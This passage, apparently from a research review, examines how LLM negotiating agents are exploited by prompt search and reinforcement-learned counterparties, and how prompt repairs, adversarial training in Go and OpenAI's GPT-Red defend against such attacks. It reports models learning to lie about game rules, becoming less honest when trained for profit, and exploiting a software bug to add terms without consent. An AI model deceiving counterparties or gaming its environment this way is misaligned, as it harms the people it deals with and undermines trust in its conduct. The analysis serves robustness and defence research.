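The prompts may explain some of this softness, because they told both agents that making a deal was important. But they gave buyers and sellers the same advice, so they can't easily explain why the sellers conceded more. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, information again didn't help the seller, but the buyers were more accommodating than before.

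The models in *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* conceded too much relative to each game's equilibrium. They were also vulnerable to anchoring and often reached inefficient outcomes, even in simple games.

Some agents give away so much that a counterparty hardly needs to search for better instructions. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tested four models as buyers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, against an ordinary seller running on Gemini 3 Flash. The seller's opening price was always above the buyer's maximum. All four buyers got almost none of the surplus, although three of them usually haggled competently by the benchmark's standards. In the profit-driven study, by contrast, the unoptimised counterparty usually got close to an even split. The extreme opening offers may explain the difference, though the two studies also used different models and prompts.

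The car sales also suggest why the search improved the counterparty so much. GPT-5.2 initially split the surplus roughly evenly with most targets, and like Qwen3-235B it may have been poor at using knowledge of the other side to its advantage. The search makes this skill unnecessary because it tries many styles of bargaining and keeps the profitable ones, whether or not anyone, including the counterparty, understands why they work.

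### Writing the lessons into the target's prompt

Wang and colleagues also collected the negotiations in which the target had agreed to a loss or, in the auction, had let the counterparty gain at least 25. They gave the transcripts to the target model and asked it to summarise its recurring mistakes as a short list of rules. They then added the rules to the start of the target's prompt, changed nothing else in it, and ran the same attack again.

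The table shows the target's average surplus when dividing 100.

| Target | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

All six targets now make a small profit on average. In the sale and the shared project, the average target surplus became positive, and in the auction the counterparty no longer gained 25 or more in any negotiation. A few lines of text produced this large improvement, and an operator can make the change in minutes without modifying the model.

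The repaired targets still do badly. An even split would give each of them 20, and the best averages 9.30. An average of 5 could come from a deal at 65 to 35 in every negotiation, which would mean the target still gives too much away. It could also come from an even split in a quarter of the negotiations and no deal in the rest, which would mean the target now turns down too many deals. Wang and colleagues do not report how many negotiations ended in a deal after the repair, or how the repaired targets treated an honest counterparty.

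The confidence intervals in this part of the study look too narrow. The stated margin for GPT-5.2's improvement of 22.4 is about ±1.6. If GPT-5.2 lost about 20 in 13 negotiations and nothing in the other seven, variation in its results before the repair would alone produce a margin of about ±4.6. The improvement is still far larger than any plausible error.

A more serious limitation is that the repaired targets faced the same attack that had produced their rules. Huang and colleagues argue that rules in a prompt work against tactics the rule writer can imagine and fail without warning against the rest. Rules drawn from real losses don't depend on the writer's imagination, but they cover only the tactics the search found. A target that learns to distrust messages from supposed auditors may still believe a false claim about delivery costs.

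Other attempts to improve negotiators through their prompts have had modest results. Microsoft Research told its buyers to consult every source of information and fight for the best outcome. This raised GPT-5.4's share of the surplus by 12 percentage points but left GPT-4.1's almost unchanged. Cosentino and colleagues required their agents to write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they would ask for. When both sides knew each other's priorities, the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient.

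The content of a rule may matter more than its firmness. In the $100 game, defenders who asked for proof tended to keep more of their money (correlation 0.38), while those who flatly refused tended to do slightly worse (−0.14). These are only correlations, and a defender may refuse more often because it is already under heavy pressure. Still, asking for proof is a sensible response to a false claim about the rules, because it lets the defender keep negotiating without acting on the claim.

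The important test of a repair is to run the search again against the repaired target. Wang and colleagues mention early results from such tests, without figures, in which most repaired targets continued to do well and a minority needed further rounds of attack and repair. These targets held up better than the simulated runner and KataGo's passing rule, both of which a newly trained opponent got past. But a search through about 60 prompts is a mild test, and a counterparty with more money at stake could run a much longer search. The rules are also still only advice to the model, and a counterparty has already persuaded it to abandon its instructions. A price limit in the surrounding software would hold whatever the model was persuaded to do.

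## Reinforcement learning against frozen language-model negotiators

Reinforcement learning changes the counterparty's weights, whereas Wang and colleagues' search changed only its instructions. The 2017 experiment also used reinforcement learning, but the learner is now a language model that already writes fluently and follows rules.

### Lying about rock-paper-scissors

The clearest example of exploitation comes from Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with 7 billion parameters, against a frozen copy of OpenAI's GPT-5 nano.

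In their game, two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both state how many coins they want. If the requests add up to more than ten, the software divides the coins in proportion to the requests. The players see both hands before the next round.

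Two honest players can average 50 points each per round if all ten coins always go to the one who values them more. If both always ask for all ten, they get five coins each and average 27.5.

Qwen did badly at first, but after about 150 training steps it began to exploit GPT-5 nano, and its score rose while GPT-5 nano's fell. At 64 games a step, those 150 steps took about 9,600 games, whereas one of Wang and colleagues' searches took about 1,200 negotiations. In some rounds, Qwen misstated which hand beats which, claimed the more valuable role for itself and asked for a split in its favour. GPT-5 nano went along with this, although it could have checked the claim against the ordinary rules of rock-paper-scissors. False claims about the rules probably also caused the worst losses in Wang and colleagues' games.

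The table shows what such a lie is worth when Qwen holds the losing hand. The figures follow from the rules of the game. Piche and colleagues do not report how often each outcome occurred.

| What happens | Qwen's points | GPT-5 nano's points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen is honest and asks for nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Both ask for all ten coins | 5 | 50 |
| GPT-5 nano believes the lie and asks for nothing | 10 | 0 |

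A successful lie earns Qwen 5 more points than simply demanding all the coins, and leaves GPT-5 nano with 50 fewer. The training reward counts only Qwen's points, so a gain of 5 is enough to make the lie more likely, however many points GPT-5 nano loses.

Piche and colleagues ran this experiment only once because of the cost of GPT-5 nano's replies, and they limited GPT-5 nano to brief reasoning. They did not test the trained model against any other opponent. They also trained several models against copies of themselves in the same game, and those models reported their hands truthfully but still requested all the coins. The model trained against GPT-5 nano may therefore have learned to lie because its target accepted its claims. A learner trained against a partner built to retaliate ended up cooperating, which also suggests that the target's behaviour determines what a model learns.

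### Learning from groups of negotiations

Piche and colleagues used a variant of group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which most of the studies below also use. The learner plays several negotiations from the same starting point, with the same item and the same private values. A program scores each one and compares it with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

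In the earlier sale, the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer values the good at 80. Suppose a learning buyer negotiates four times with the frozen seller and is scored on its surplus.

| Negotiation | Outcome | Buyer's surplus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deal at 70 | 10 | −0.45 |
| 2 | Deal at 60 | 20 | +0.45 |
| 3 | Deal at 50 | 30 | +1.34 |
| 4 | No deal | 0 | −1.34 |

The average surplus is 15 and the standard deviation is about 11.2. Training makes everything the buyer wrote in the third negotiation more likely and everything it wrote in the fourth less likely. This method gives every word in a negotiation the same credit, including the greeting, whereas the 2017 method gave later words more credit.

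Comparing attempts at the same item within a group corrects for the luck of drawing an easy one. A buyer that gets a bargain on an easy item earns no credit for it if its other three attempts went equally well. But if all four attempts end in refusal, every advantage is zero and the buyer learns nothing from them.

Two safeguards keep the learner from changing too fast. Clipping removes the incentive to push a word's probability further once it has moved by a set proportion, often 20%, in one update. A penalty for drifting away from the original model helps keep the language readable. Lewis and colleagues had to mix in extra imitation training to keep their agent's language readable.

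The training adjusts only the learner's own words. It needs the frozen target's replies, but not its weights.

### Five attempts to train better negotiators

Most researchers who trained bargaining models this way in 2026 wanted to build better negotiators, not attackers. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer to haggle over hundreds of Amazon products. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), largely the same team froze that buyer and trained a seller to bargain with three copies of it at once. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained seller models of four sizes to negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms. Earlier sections introduced the other two studies, one by Bergemann and colleagues and the other titled *Used Car Salesbots?*.

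| Study | Trained agent | Frozen opponent in training | Result, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, buyer | Qwen3-30B | The same model, untrained | 24% → 84% of the surplus in completed deals |
| Liu and colleagues, seller | Qwen3-30B | Three copies of the trained buyer | 5% → 70% of the gap between cost and list price in completed deals |
| Bergemann and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and 14B, in both roles | GPT-4.1 | 22% → 20% of the surplus for the 8B buyer |
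| *Used Car Salesbots?* | Qwen3-8B, as buyer or seller | The same model, untrained | Price moved by 35–47% of the surplus in the trained side's favour |
| Tabacof and Joglekar | Gemma 4 sellers, 2.3B to 31B | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini | Score of 0.53 → 0.60 for the 12B seller against two new buyers |

B stands for billions of parameters. The results are on different scales, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. Some of the variation comes from differences in the rewards, especially in how each one treats a failed negotiation.

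Liu and colleagues rewarded their buyer with the share of the surplus it captured. A failed negotiation scored 0, and an offer above the buyer's own budget scored −1. Their software also blocked any sale below the seller's cost, so the buyer could not learn to profit from a seller that failed to keep to its own limit. This rule makes sense for training a good negotiator, but it means the experiment could not have revealed the most damaging kind of exploitation, in which the target agrees to a loss.

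Tabacof and Joglekar gave their sellers a reward between 0 and 1 for a deal and −0.3 for no deal. Even the worst possible contract is therefore better than none, so a seller trained this way has no reason to walk away. Another counterparty might take advantage of that.

Bergemann and colleagues used a reward that gave a ruinous deal the same surplus score as a sensible refusal. The effect of this reward is clearest when their two stages of training are considered separately. They first trained the models to imitate negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, then applied reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1.

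| Stage | 8B buyer's share against GPT-4.1 | 8B buyer's share against o3-mini | 14B seller's deal rate against GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.4% | 11.2% | 97.3% |
| After imitation | 40.8% | 36.1% | 49.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 20.4% | 11.6% | 99.0% |

Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms. Reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent then taught them to close deals again, but it also made the 8B seller easier to exploit. When no price could suit both sides, that seller agreed to a bad deal with o3-mini 4% of the time before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

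### What the agents learned to do

Liu and colleagues tracked how their buyer's bargaining changed during training. The untrained model opened close to its maximum budget. Within about 12 training updates it had learned to open much lower, and over the next eight or so updates the sellers often walked away. The buyer then raised its opening offers slightly and closed more deals. From about the thirtieth update it lowered them again, but it still reached agreement in about 90% of negotiations.

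In one of their examples, a beauty product is listed at $70 and the buyer has a budget of $56. The untrained buyer opened at $50 and ended up offering its whole budget. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and then $30, and falsely said it could go no higher. The seller accepted $30.

Liu and colleagues attribute the later gains to persuasion because the buyer made lower offers in longer conversations without losing deals. But a seller that concedes a little each round would produce the same pattern, whatever the buyer wrote. To separate the two explanations, they would have had to let the buyer make the same offers without messages.

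*Used Car Salesbots?* reports a test of this kind. In each round, its buyer and seller simultaneously submit an offer and a short message, and they trade at the midpoint once the buyer's bid reaches the seller's price. When the researchers suppressed the messages, the trained buyer's price advantage shrank from 22% of the surplus to about 1%. The trained seller kept its price advantage but reached a deal in only 2.5% of its negotiations, down from 63%. The messages seem to have helped the buyer get a better price and helped the seller keep the other side negotiating despite extreme offers.

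The seller that faced three buyers could send only seven messages in total. It learned to quote the full list price to each buyer, see who raised their bid, and use its remaining messages on that buyer. In one example, the item cost the seller $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99. The best buyer raised its bid from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50, while the seller stuck to the list price. The untrained seller had talked to only one buyer and sold for $19.

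That target was the same buyer that had learned to take 84% of the surplus from a frozen seller, but that training did not protect it from a seller trained against it. The trained seller closed 99.5% of its deals with the buyer that had the highest budget, although it never saw the budgets. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 contacted more buyers on average but found the one with the highest budget in only 38% of its deals.

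Tabacof and Joglekar's larger sellers learned to specify most of the contract in their first message. At the more successful of two training settings, the 12B seller did this in 77% of negotiations, up from 2%, and the 31B seller in nearly all of them, up from 26%. The first proposal was worth about 0.13 more to the seller than the final contract, on a scale from 0 to 1. This resembles the anchoring that Takenami and colleagues measured, but the opening may not have caused the sellers' improvement, since the 4.5B seller improved more than either of the larger ones and opened this way only 21% of the time.

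Only part of these gains came at the buyer's expense. The two settings differed in the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. At the lower rate, the buyers' losses equaled about 90% of the 12B and 31B sellers' gains. At the higher rate, they equaled only about half, because the two sides also found contracts worth more in total. Training for profit can teach an agent to increase a contract's total value as well as its own share, at least when the contract has several terms to trade.

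### Stronger but less honest

*Used Car Salesbots?* also measured how training affected honesty. GPT-5.2 read each negotiation with access to both sides' true limits and rated the agents' honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest). Without this training, Claude, GPT and Qwen models that had information the other side lacked already scored low, averaging between 1.0 and 1.3, which means they usually misled without quite lying.

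Training Qwen3-8B for profit lowered its honesty further, although the reward had no term for honesty or deception. The researchers trained each role with GRPO and with CISPO, a related algorithm that limits updates differently. The changes below come from the setting each agent trained in, where it knew the other side's limit but the other side did not know its limit. A positive price change favours the seller.

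| Trained agent | Change in price, as a share of the surplus | Change in honesty (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

The CISPO seller's average price was slightly above the buyer's maximum, so the untrained buyer lost money on the average deal. Before the seller was trained, the same buyer had kept 63% of the surplus in its deals. Unlike the seller in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the buyer had no software limit to stop it from agreeing to a loss. The CISPO seller's harder bargaining also lowered its deal rate by 28 percentage points.

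The finding that honesty fell is fairly secure, because a second judge, Zhipu's GLM 5.2, re-rated all the negotiations and also found a drop. The size of the drop is less certain, because the two judges drew the line between lying and misleading in different places, and the only human check was one researcher's ratings of 20 negotiations. In the main experiments, the algorithm learned from the rank order of the scores in each group. Using the raw scores instead halved the CISPO buyer's loss of honesty but barely changed the GRPO buyer's.

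How much of the money came from lying is less clear. GPT-5.2 also rated how readily each agent believed the other side. It rated the untrained buyer 0.46 points more trusting, on a 4-point scale, when the buyer faced the GRPO seller. The buyer's rating did not change detectably with the CISPO seller, yet that seller took more of its money. In another experiment, the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself. In their published example, its messages were as bland as the untrained model's and only its offers had become more extreme, so a monitor that looked for lies in the text would have found little wrong.

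### General skill or a weakness in one target

If a trained counterparty exploits a weakness specific to one target, the target's owner might remove the weakness by switching to a different model. Switching would help much less if the counterparty bargains well with everyone. Testing the counterparty against negotiators held out of its training can help distinguish the two cases.

Liu and colleagues give the best evidence of general skill. They trained their buyer against a frozen Qwen3-30B seller, then tested it against a GPT-5.4 seller that it had not trained against. The table shows average rewards, where 1 means capturing the whole surplus.

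| Buyer | Against the training seller | Against the GPT-5.4 seller |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.01 | −0.27 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

The trained buyer's reward fell by almost half when it changed opponents, but so did GPT-5.4's, because the GPT-5.4 seller was simply tougher. The trained buyer earned 1.9 times as much as GPT-5.4 against the familiar seller and 2.2 times as much against the unfamiliar one. A buyer that had merely found a flaw in Qwen3-30B would have lost that lead. (The untrained Qwen buyer makes a poor comparison, because much of its low reward came from penalties for exceeding its budget.)

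The buyer's deal rates suggest that it had adapted to its training partner. It reached agreement in 92% of negotiations with Qwen3-30B, the seller it had trained against, but in only 75% with GPT-5.4. When GPT-5.4 was the buyer, its deal rate hardly changed between the two sellers. The trained buyer may have learned how hard it could push Qwen3-30B and then pushed just as hard against a seller that ended negotiations sooner.

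Liu and colleagues also told the seller to behave in three difficult ways. The buyer's reward was 0.70 against a seller that pleaded desperately for a higher price, 0.50 against one that insulted and threatened it, and 0.12 against one that refused almost everything. GPT-5.4 earned 0.38, 0.13 and about zero against the same sellers. These tests changed the seller's instructions but, as far as the description goes, not its underlying model, so the buyer's results could still depend on a weakness in Qwen3-30B. For the seller's owner, changing its tone did little to reduce the buyer's advantage, while telling it to hold firm removed most of that advantage along with many possible deals.

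Bergemann and colleagues' 8B buyer shows no sign of having learned to exploit GPT-4.1, because its share against that model was no larger after training against it than before. The buyer's earlier gains from imitation look like general skill, since they carried over to both GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, neither of which had supplied the examples.

The results in Tabacof and Joglekar's study depend on how hard they trained the sellers. They tested every seller against two buyers not used in training, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. The trained 4.5B, 12B and 31B sellers all did better than their untrained versions on average across these two buyers. The trained 12B seller also outscored Sonnet 5 and Terra when those models acted as sellers, although the untrained 12B model was already about as good as they were. The gains were harder to detect in used-car sales, which the training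 had left out.

Tabacof and Joglekar also trained a 2.3B seller at ten times the lower learning rate. Its average score was the highest of any 2.3B seller and 0.05 above the untrained model's. But it scored 0.175 higher against Terra than against Sonnet 5, while the gap for the other 2.3B sellers was between 0.03 and 0.08. If the untrained model's gap was in that range, training raised the seller's score by about 0.10 to 0.12 against Terra and left it unchanged or slightly lower against Sonnet 5. Both buyers it trained against were GPT models, like Terra, so it probably learned something that works on GPT models in particular, although one test buyer from each company is too few to be sure.

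Pieces of this seller's formatted commands also leaked into 92% of its messages. Its improvement came entirely from what the buyers lost, with no gain from trading across terms. It had also learned to exploit a bug in the training software. During training, a seller that accepted an offer could attach new terms to the acceptance, and the software would apply them without the buyer's consent. In the final tests, where the software ignored these added terms, the seller attached them to 56% of the acceptances that closed a deal, compared with at most 10% for the other sellers. Someone training a counterparty against a real company's system could find such a bug in the same way, and the company would lose money however well its language model bargained.

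The experiment with three buyers can't separate skill from exploitation. Liu and colleagues also tested the seller against what they describe as a varied pool of buyers, all of them versions of one model saved at different points in a single training run. This test also added two buyers, changed the buyers' budgets and let them choose their own opening offers. The trained seller's reward fell only from 0.58 to 0.54, which shows that it could cope with a new market. GPT-5.1's reward rose from 0.12 to 0.40 in the same test, so a good deal of the trained seller's large lead in the original setting came from that setting. Liu and colleagues found that the highest opening offer now came from the richest buyer 64% of the time, which made that buyer easier for any seller to find.

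*Used Car Salesbots?* tests its trained agents on more expensive goods, up to $10,000, and finds that they keep their advantage, which means they had not merely memorised a few prices. Their opponent was still the untrained Qwen3-8B, so the test does not show how they would do against new opponents.

The same study offers indirect evidence that the buyer's gain was specific to the seller it trained against. The researchers also trained a model against itself in both roles, so its opponent kept changing. Both models then bought from the frozen, untrained seller, knowing its limit. The buyer trained against this seller lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus, while the self-trained model lowered it by only 1% to 5%, depending on the algorithm. The comparison is not clean, because the self-trained model had to learn both roles and every combination of who knew what, and the sellers' replies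 were more random in its tests.

A better experiment would train one counterparty against each of two targets, then test each on the other's target. If both did well against both targets, they would have learned to bargain, whereas success only against their own targets would mean they had learned to exploit them. None of these studies did this, and Piche and colleagues did not test their model on a second target. Qwen's false claims about rock-paper-scissors may work on many small models or only on GPT-5 nano.

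## Retraining an agent on the attacks that beat it

If a trained counterparty beats an agent, the agent's owner can train the agent against that counterparty, which is called adversarial training. The prompt repairs described earlier were a simpler version, in which the target agent received written rules and its weights stayed the same.

### Why the test needs a new attacker

Adversarial training is a loop. The developer freezes the target and trains an attacker against it, then freezes the attacker and trains the target until it can resist the attacks. The developer then freezes the target again and trains another attacker. Without this last step, the developer can mistake a failed defence for a successful one.

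Suppose a counterparty has learned to keep refusing without making an offer until the conceding seller in the earlier example lowers its price to its cost of 40. The owner retrains the seller on these deals, and the seller learns to stop at 60 against a buyer that does this. The old counterparty now pays 60, so the seller gains 20 instead of nothing. But a counterparty trained against the new seller learns that naming any price, even 1, restarts the concessions, and it buys at 40 again.

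Call the retrained seller π₁, the old counterparty φ₀, and the best response to the retrained seller φ₁. By the definition of a best response,

surplus of φ₀ against π₁ ≤ surplus of φ₁ against π₁

In the example, the left side is 20 and the right side is 40. Replaying the old attack measures only the left side, but the owner needs to know the right side. A re-optimised attack gives a lower bound on the right side.

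*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, makes the same argument about software that detects malicious text. A developer can train a detector on the benchmark's attacks, but the benchmark then searches for new attacks against the improved detector, so the attacker always moves last. The owner of a frozen negotiating agent is in the same position after each release.

### Training KataGo on known attack positions

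The most thorough test of this loop comes from Go. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defences against the cyclic attack, in which a weak player captures a large ring of KataGo's stones. They expected Go to be a favourable case because the programs are far stronger than people, an attacker can make only legal moves, and a novice can quickly learn to stop the attack.

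KataGo's developers had already built the first defence. From December 2022, 0.08% of the program's self-play games started from handmade positions based on the attack, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more such positions. The original attacker no longer won any games against the defended program. Tseng and colleagues then continued training the attacker against that program (fine-tuning), and it won 92% of games with only a slight change of strategy.

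They say this fine-tuning used 8% as much compute as the defence. The figure seems to compare about 1,450 GPU-days of attack training with about 18,400 GPU-days of KataGo training since the defence began. (A GPU-day is one day's work by one graphics chip.) Most of those 18,400 GPU-days went on ordinary self-play. The games that started from attack positions, which were meant to stop the attack, probably took only a few dozen GPU-days. That is far less than the attack training used.

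The contest went through several rounds. Tseng and colleagues put the superhuman threshold for the December 2023 network at 64 visits per move.

| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defence | Original cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic, fine-tuned on this network | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, fine-tuned again | 4,096 | 65% |
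| December 2023 | New "gift" attacker | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, fine-tuned on this network | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | The same attacker | 65,536 | 56% |

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the two attackers that had beaten the December network to its training. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's from 91% to zero. Testing against only those two attackers would have missed a remaining weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker from May 2023 for another 293 GPU-days against the May 2024 network, and it won 75% of its games.

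The gift attacker found a different weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained it from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to capture rings. It learned to set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks such forbidden moves. KataGo's developer found that older networks also misjudged these positions, so the defence probably did not create the weakness, and earlier attackers had not found it.

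### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence repeated the loop nine times. In each round, the target played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The self-play was meant to preserve the target's general skill, because training with more attack games had often made it much weaker in preliminary tests. The attacker then trained against the new target.

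With 256 visits per move, the target quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against each attacker it trained on. It also kept its defences against attackers from earlier rounds, because games from those rounds stayed in its training data.

Tseng and colleagues then tested the final target by training the ninth attacker against it, without retraining the target in response. This attacker won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, and its total training took 26% as much compute as the target's.

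A new attacker that had never played the target's earlier versions won 81% of games against the target at 512 visits, and its training used less than 5% as much compute as the target's. Another attacker, which started from the original cyclic attacker, won 91% at the same setting and used 9% as much. Both new attackers searched slightly more than the target in these games, with 600 visits to its 512, but that was not the main reason they won. The first still won 13% of games with no search.

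All these attackers captured rings, differing mainly in the shape and position of the stones inside the ring. A person who understands one version of the attack can stop them all by capturing the inner group first, but the target seems to have learned to defend against each version more or less separately.

A failed attack does not necessarily mean that its target is robust. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their targets, but the ninth attacker beat every one of those targets, even with deep search. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck refining poor versions of the attack.

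The compute figures also show that the defence fell short in finding new attacks. Over the nine rounds, training the target to resist known attacks took 282 GPU-days, while training attackers to find new ones took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The defender has to find many attacks to cover the possibilities, but an outside attacker needs only one that the defender missed.

### Changing the network

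The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with the transformer mentioned earlier. Tseng and colleagues trained it from scratch, and it won two of three games against professionals.

A fine-tuned cyclic attacker won 78% of games against this transformer-based program at 65,536 visits, where the program's play is estimated to be superhuman. Without fine-tuning, the original attacker still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The transformer's 16 layers may have been too few to follow a large ring, although it also misjudged a ring on an 11-by-11 board, where there is much less to follow.

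Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, the training method the vulnerable programs share. A program trained only against opponents like itself may rarely encounter the positions that would correct its mistake. The researchers do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. Similarly, a firm that switches its bargaining agent to another model can't be sure this will remove a weakness, because models with different designs may have learned the same one from similar data.

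### What the Go defences achieved

The defences did make the programs harder to beat. At 4,096 visits, the two new attackers won only 4% and 5% of their games against the target from the nine-round defence. Their training had also stopped making progress, but this does not prove the target was safe. The original attacker had improved little for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The ninth attacker had also already beaten the same target at greater depth.

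At shallow search, the defence did little to increase the compute needed for an attack. After 500 GPU-days, the first new attacker was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original attacker learned to beat undefended KataGo. The defence also made the program slightly weaker at ordinary Go. It lost 66% of games to the undefended version when both used 4,096 visits, though it remained well above human level.

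Nobody seems to have published a successful defence of a Go program against a re-optimised attack since Tseng and colleagues published their results in the proceedings of AAAI, an AI conference, in April 2025. They suggested generating a much wider variety of attacks, or letting the target keep learning while attackers probe it. OpenAI has since tried something close to the first idea with language models.

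### Training language models against a moving attacker

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model of the same name that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, which the company could use to make its other models more robust. OpenAI trained GPT-Red at the same time as a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when a valid attack worked, and a defender earned one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. Defenders had to complete the task because they could otherwise succeed by refusing to do anything.

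In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues compared three kinds of attacker for training a defender. The first was an ordinary model instructed to attack, the second could also try its attacks on the defender and refine them, and the third learned alongside the defender. The defender trained against the third attacker improved fastest and fairly steadily, and it finished as the most robust on tests not used in its training.

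Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against a fixed defender. These attackers did well mainly against that defender and were more likely to settle on one style of attack. The researchers give no figures for this comparison.

When an early version of the attacker trained against nine frozen defenders, it learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses, so the attacks it found for one often failed on another. Training against a single learning defender often led to the same problem, so the researchers used a group of learning defenders instead.

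The production model GPT-5.6 did not take part in the joint training. OpenAI trained it on GPT-Red's attacks after GPT-Red had finished training, according to the company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026). GPT-5.6 still resisted 95.9% of one hard class of attacks, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.6 Sol, the version in the announcement, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which arrive in the chat itself. OpenAI found no loss of normal abilities and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

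Attacks through other channels, such as web pages or emails, remain harder to resist, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports higher failure rates in tests of them. Wallace and colleagues report robustness of 50% to 89% on attacks, datasets and types of task held out of training, though scoring errors account for some of the shortfall. A supplier could attack a bargaining agent either way, by typing into its chat window or by sending an email that the agent reads while working for its owner.

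In a smaller study, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) also found that joint training helps, and they tested the result with freshly run attacks. They trained an attacker and a defender together, starting from small open-weight models. The attacker reworded requests to get harmful answers. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B before and after training.

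| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks, prepared on other models | 31.6% | 4.7% |
| Another model rewrites the request repeatedly | 45.0% | 7.2% |
| Tree search over rewritten requests | 48.8% | 10.0% |
| Search that uses the defender's weights | 61.6% | 25.3% |

Only the stored attacks in the first row are a fixed set. The tree search, which Wang and colleagues adapted for their profit-driven counterparties, succeeded about twice as often against the trained defender as the stored attacks did. The last method produces unreadable strings of text, which the training did not cover. The defence clearly helped against every attack, but the results for the stored attacks overstate how well it works.

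Paulus and colleagues also repeated the training with an attacker that learned to write requests in the right format but not to attack better. The stored attacks succeeded about as often against the resulting defender as against the original one (5.1% versus 4.7%), but attacks on another benchmark succeeded 16.6% of the time instead of 8.5%. Training against an attacker that keeps improving seems to help most with less obvious attacks.

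This robustness sometimes came with more refusals of harmless requests. A Llama model trained in the same way answered 69.9% of the requests in a benchmark of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, down from 98.8%, although it improved slightly on another benchmark. In bargaining, the equivalent mistake would be to treat an honest buyer's low offer as an attack.

Good results also may no longer hold once the model changes. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that single attempts at persuasion got harmful answers 0.42% of the time from Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% of the time from the minor update that followed. The update was safer in another area that its developers had worked on. An owner who updates a model therefore needs to repeat the attack, even if the update was meant to improve safety.

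### Why Go and language models may give different answers

Part of the difference lies in the tests. Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against their finished targets. Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red try its attacks on GPT-5.6 and revise them, a much harder test than replaying stored messages, and it succeeded less than 4% of the time in one set of held-out scenarios. But they do not report training GPT-Red, or any other attacker, further against the finished GPT-5.6. The Go defences also looked excellent before they faced newly trained attackers.

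A failure rate of 0.05% is an average over attempts, and an attacker may make many. If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a model that resists an attack once may resist it every time. But a counterparty needs only one message that works reliably, and an average over other messages does not show whether one exists.

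There are also reasons to think the language models did become more robust. GPT-Red trained against many defenders on many kinds of task, using about as much compute as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. The nine-round Go defence faced a single line of attackers, each trained from the previous one, and all of them captured rings. A defender that has seen more varied attacks is more likely to learn a general defence.

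The defence may also be easier for language models to learn. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by their source, so that text in an email cannot override the owner's instructions. A model that learns this rule can apply it to attacks it has never seen. People can counter the Go attack with a similarly simple rule, capturing the inner group in time, but the Go networks did not learn it from thousands of examples. Nobody has shown that this explains the difference, since the two programmes differ in many other ways.

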